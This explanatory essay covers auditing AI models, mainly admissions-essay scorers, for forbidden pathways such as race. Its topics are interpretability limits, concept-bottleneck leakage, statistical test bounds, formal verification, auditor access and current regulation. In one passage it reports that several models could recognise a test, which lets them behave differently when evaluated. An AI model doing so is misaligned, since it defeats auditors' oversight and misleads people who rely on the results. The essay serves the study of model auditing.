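Even a strict test can accept several contradictory explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to list every circuit, meaning a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 valid interpretations each. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that could be carrying them out. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways in total. Larger networks generally had more explanations, though training one network on several tasks reduced the number.

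Yavuz found a similar problem in three pretrained language models. The models answered questions that took two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Copying 12 neurons' values from a question about the first step usually made the model give the first step's answer, such as "France", instead of the final one. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. When the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone in 3 of 10 questions for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. An auditor who finds a set of neurons that controls a decision therefore can't assume it is the only one.

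Different circuits may perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that were copying sequences of common or rare words. The circuits looked specialised for either common or rare words, but they worked almost as well on the other kind. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99 percent of their performance.

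Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if an explanation predicts and controls behaviour well enough for its purpose. That seems right for a pathway rule, as long as every explanation that passes the tests leads to the same conclusion about the forbidden influence. If the leftover influence is half a point under one credible choice of perseverance activations and five points under another, the auditor should report both figures, as she would report the bounds on an effect that the data do not identify.

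She also has to limit how complex the mapping between the proposed graph and the network's activations can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, any algorithm that gives the same outputs as a network can be mapped to it perfectly, under fairly mild assumptions, one of which is that no layer loses information about the input. A flexible enough mapping can then recover the whole essay from the activations, work out what the graph predicts, and write in activations that produce that answer. The graph would appear to describe the network even though the mapping had computed the answer itself.

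In one demonstration, language models had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. Flexible mappings matched a simple algorithm to the models with perfect accuracy, even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. A developer could misuse this flexibility on the quota essay by choosing a mapping that makes all the influence of race appear to pass through perseverance.

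Linear mappings, such as the subspace that Nguyen and Tan used for race, avoid the problem because they can't do as much computation themselves, but they might miss a concept that a network stores in a more complicated way. Some small networks store information like that, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known example of a pretrained language model storing a variable that affects its output this way. An auditor should choose the type of mapping in advance, test it on new essays, and repeat the search on a copy of the model with random weights. If she finds "perseverance" just as easily in the random copy, she has learned nothing about the real model from the search.

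*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the formal definition of causal abstraction is all-or-nothing, which makes partial explanations hard to grade. There is no mathematical cut-off for partial matches, so someone has to decide whether a match like Nguyen and Tan's, at 85 percent, is good enough for a finding of compliance.

### The part of the computation that nobody has explained

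An auditor could look for forbidden routes by translating the network into sparse features and tracing how they lead from the essay to the score, but current translations leave a lot out. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to replace part of the computation in each layer of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, with sparse features. The best left 27 percent of the variation in those parts' outputs unexplained. About 38 percent of the traced influence on the model's answers came from "error nodes", which stand for everything the features fail to reproduce. In an audited model, a bonus for race could be part of what the features miss.

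Doubling the number of features reduced the unexplained variation by about 11 percent. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained variation would take roughly 76 times as many features.

The 27 and 38 percent measure different things, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns against treating such figures as interchangeable. A single figure can also mislead. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained sparse features that explained 99.96 percent of the variation in another Qwen model's activations. But nearly all of that variation lay along one direction and came from a few extremely large activations. The features missed 33 percent of the variation in the remaining directions, which would probably hold most of the information about an essay.

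Delisle and Tan also trained the features several times from different random starting points. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no close match in another run, compared with 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Removing the dominant direction before training fixed most of this inconsistency. Without such a correction, two auditors studying the same model could list different features as important.

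An auditor can still measure leftover influence from the parts of the network that nobody can interpret. She changes only the perseverance activations and lets the rest of the network run normally. If the score hardly moves when she changes the church, the uninterpreted parts added little for that pair of essays. But without an explanation of how the model produced the score, she has little reason beyond repeated testing to expect the same result on the next pair.

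### How far a clean set of tests can go

If a model breaks the rule on a share p of essays, the chance that n independent tests find no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1 percent and n = 3,000, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. An auditor who finds no violations in 3,000 tests can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about 0.1 percent. When no violations are found, the upper limit at this confidence level is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

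A vendor that scores 500,000 applications a year could pass all 3,000 tests and still treat up to 500 people a year unlawfully. Reducing that limit to 10 people would take about 150,000 tests without a violation. If one of the 3,000 tests finds a violation, the limit on the violation rate rises from 0.1 percent to about 0.16 percent.

The calculation requires the auditor to define a violation before testing, such as a change of more than 2 points when the church changes. It also requires the tests to be independent. If she makes 3,000 essays by putting different names into 30 templates, she may have little more evidence than 30 tests would give.

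The limit applies only to essays like the ones she sampled. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 mention a historically Black church. Finding no violations among those 30 shows only that the violation rate for such essays is below about 10 percent, and the model may be most likely to go wrong on them. The result provides no evidence about essays in Spanish if she tested none, and little about real applications if the model can recognise a test, as several models did in Vohra and Ravikiran's experiments.

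The match between activations and concepts can also depend on the inputs, as it did for Nguyen and Tan's subspace. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) notes that the conditions under which researchers learn an abstraction affect how well it generalises. An auditor should therefore test the match separately for each format and each important group of essays, including rare groups that would barely appear in a random sample.

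### Models that must decide through named concepts

A developer could avoid searching a model for perseverance by building one that scores it explicitly. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network reads the input and scores a list of named concepts, and another part makes the decision from those scores alone. A university could choose perseverance, leadership and academic preparation as the concepts and leave out race. This model would appear to have no forbidden pathway.

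Concept scores can carry information unrelated to their names, which researchers call leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model whose task was to identify men and whose score for "young" encoded the name of a basketball team. An essay reader could similarly report perseverance as 0.81 for some applicants and 0.83 for others, with the last digit indicating race. The part that makes the decision could learn to use that digit.

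Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, tested whether a concept bottleneck reduces gender bias. Their models named the activity in a photograph, such as frying. Most of the concepts were objects and places, such as a stove or a kitchen. They measured how much more a model's answers revealed about the person's gender than equally accurate answers with random errors would. The figure was 8.68 percent for an ordinary network and 8.19 percent for the bottleneck, even though most of the concepts had no connection with gender.

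Part of the problem was the number of concepts. For one photograph of frying, 332 concepts contributed to the model's answer. The 307 smallest contributions added up to about as much as the eight largest, and when Tong and colleagues kept only the top 25, the answer changed to "cooking". A person who read only the largest contributions would have missed the ones that decided the answer. When they removed the concepts most closely linked to gender and retrained the model, it leaked gender through other concepts. Their best combination of methods reduced the bias by 28 percent with little loss of accuracy, but a pathway rule also forbids the remaining 72 percent.

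One sign of leakage is accuracy higher than anyone could achieve from the true concepts, and *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures this excess. Other measures compare how much the predicted concepts reveal about the answer with how much the true concepts do. A low score does not always mean a model is safe. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored almost zero on two such measures because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the answer directly from the image.

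A stricter design passes on only a yes or no for each concept, so no extra information can be carried in the decimal places of a probability. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, notes that this often reduces accuracy. In sorting photographs into 100 categories, the ordinary yes-or-no version was right 38.0 percent of the time, and the version that passed on probabilities was right 39.3 percent of the time. Park's new version also uses yes-or-no concepts but accounts for which ones tend to occur together. It reached 40.0 percent, and Park found no leakage in it.

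Yes-or-no concepts limit how much hidden information the model's answers can carry, but they do not make its judgements fair. The model might answer "yes" to perseverance more readily when an essay mentions an AME church. Combined answers to many concepts can also reveal race, since 20 yes-or-no answers allow more than a million patterns.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a good representation as sufficient, meaning it keeps all the information about its concept, and minimal, meaning it keeps nothing else. To test an essay-reading model, an auditor could collect essays that human readers gave the same mark for perseverance and check whether the model's score for perseverance, or the matching activations in an ordinary network, still predict the author's race. If they do, the permitted concept may be carrying the attribute. The human readers may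 also have missed real differences in perseverance or shared the model's bias, so the auditor should repeat the check with matched pairs such as the two church essays.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) observes that forcing a model to rely on its concepts alone can make it much less accurate. A developer who only wants good predictions may therefore accept some leakage, but a university bound by a pathway rule can do so only if it can show that the rule permits the extra information. A bottleneck still makes the auditor's work easier, because she can read the perseverance score directly and see whether it changes with the church.

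### Proving fairness for every input

Sampling leaves room for rare violations, whereas a mathematical proof can rule them out. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, check networks that make predictions from tables. They use two copies of the network and give both the same ordinary inputs, x, but different protected attributes, z₁ and z₂. A program called a solver then searches for any x that makes the outputs differ by more than a tolerance ε. If it proves that no such x exists, then

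|F(x, z₁) − F(x, z₂)| ≤ ε for every x, z₁ and z₂.

Each unit in these networks either outputs zero or passes on a weighted sum, so the solver can treat the network as a large set of linear cases and rule out many at once instead of trying every input.

When a network is unfair, the solver returns an example, and the researchers search from it for worse ones. On census records used to predict income, they found an average of 2,245 cases in which changing only the protected attributes changed the outcome. In the most extreme of these, fewer than four, changing the protected attributes while holding the ordinary inputs fixed produced 19 distinct groups of predictions. A random sample of a few thousand records could easily have missed all of those cases.

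The guarantee has a gap that matters for pathway rules. It holds all the ordinary inputs fixed, including proxies, so a network that ignores the race entry and relies on the postcode would pass. An auditor could close the gap by sorting the inputs into permitted ones, q, and proxies, p, and requiring

|F(q, p₁, z₁) − F(q, p₂, z₂)| ≤ ε for every combination.

If race could influence the decision only through q, this would prove compliance up to the tolerance ε. But a model that meets the condition can make almost no use of p, so the developer might as well delete those inputs. The proof also takes q as given, even if q includes a biased rating.

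Size is the other obstacle. Akash and colleagues describe exhaustive verification as hard to scale, and a language model has billions of weights. A solver would also need a list of every essay that differs from another only in race, and there is no agreed way to produce one. A university could use a language model to turn each essay into a few yes-or-no concepts, and a small, verified network to turn those into a score. The proof would then cover the scoring, but an auditor would still have to test how the language model judged the concepts.

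### When the model changes

A finding of compliance applies to one version of a model. Retraining can move the model's internal representations, so an auditor then has to find the representation of perseverance again and repeat the tests that used it.

An earlier result can become out of date even if the weights stay the same, because of a longer prompt like the ones Karvonen and Marks used, a new application form, or a change in who applies. The developer should record the exact version, prompt and input format that the auditor tested. The auditor should also keep some test essays secret, since a developer who trains on all of them can improve the result without improving the model.

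### What an outside auditor needs

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, distinguish four levels of access to a model. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations. De facto white-box access lets the auditor run any process on the model but not copy its weights, and white-box access is unrestricted. Tlaie and Farrell wrote that most outside evaluations were still black-box.

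| Evidence | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Whether swapping the church changes the score | inputs and outputs |
| Whether activations reveal race | reading activations |
| Inflation and leftover influence | reading and changing activations |
| Whether the same search succeeds with random weights | running her own code on the model and a random copy |
| A proof for every input | the full weights, or a solver that the developer runs under her control |

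De facto white-box access would be enough for all the essay tests. Tlaie and Farrell prefer evaluations at the developer's premises but consider them unfeasible for now. They propose secure computing environments and confidentiality agreements to reduce the risk that someone will steal the model through remote access. An auditor also needs a legal right to publish her findings or give them to a court, since a company may be able to keep its own tests private, as Workday did in *Mobley*.

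### What developers must show under current rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems for recruitment, university admission and credit scoring as high-risk. Their developers must examine training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, explain the system's general logic and main design choices, and document their tests, including measures of potentially discriminatory impacts. For most of these systems, developers assess compliance themselves and must do so again after a substantial modification. Regulators can demand the documentation and data, and can obtain the source code if other checks prove insufficient. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

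California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make the quality, scope and results of an employer's bias testing relevant to discrimination claims. New York City requires many hiring tools to undergo a yearly independent audit that compares selection rates by sex and by race. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class.

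None of these rules requires evidence about the pathways inside a model. The EU's documentation could include such evidence, and a Californian employer could offer it in its defence, but reporting outcomes alone could satisfy the testing rules in both places. Illinois comes closest because it forbids a specific pathway, the use of zip codes as a proxy. But the employer does not have to prove that its model avoids that pathway, and a model that never receives a zip code might still infer where an applicant lives from the name of a school.
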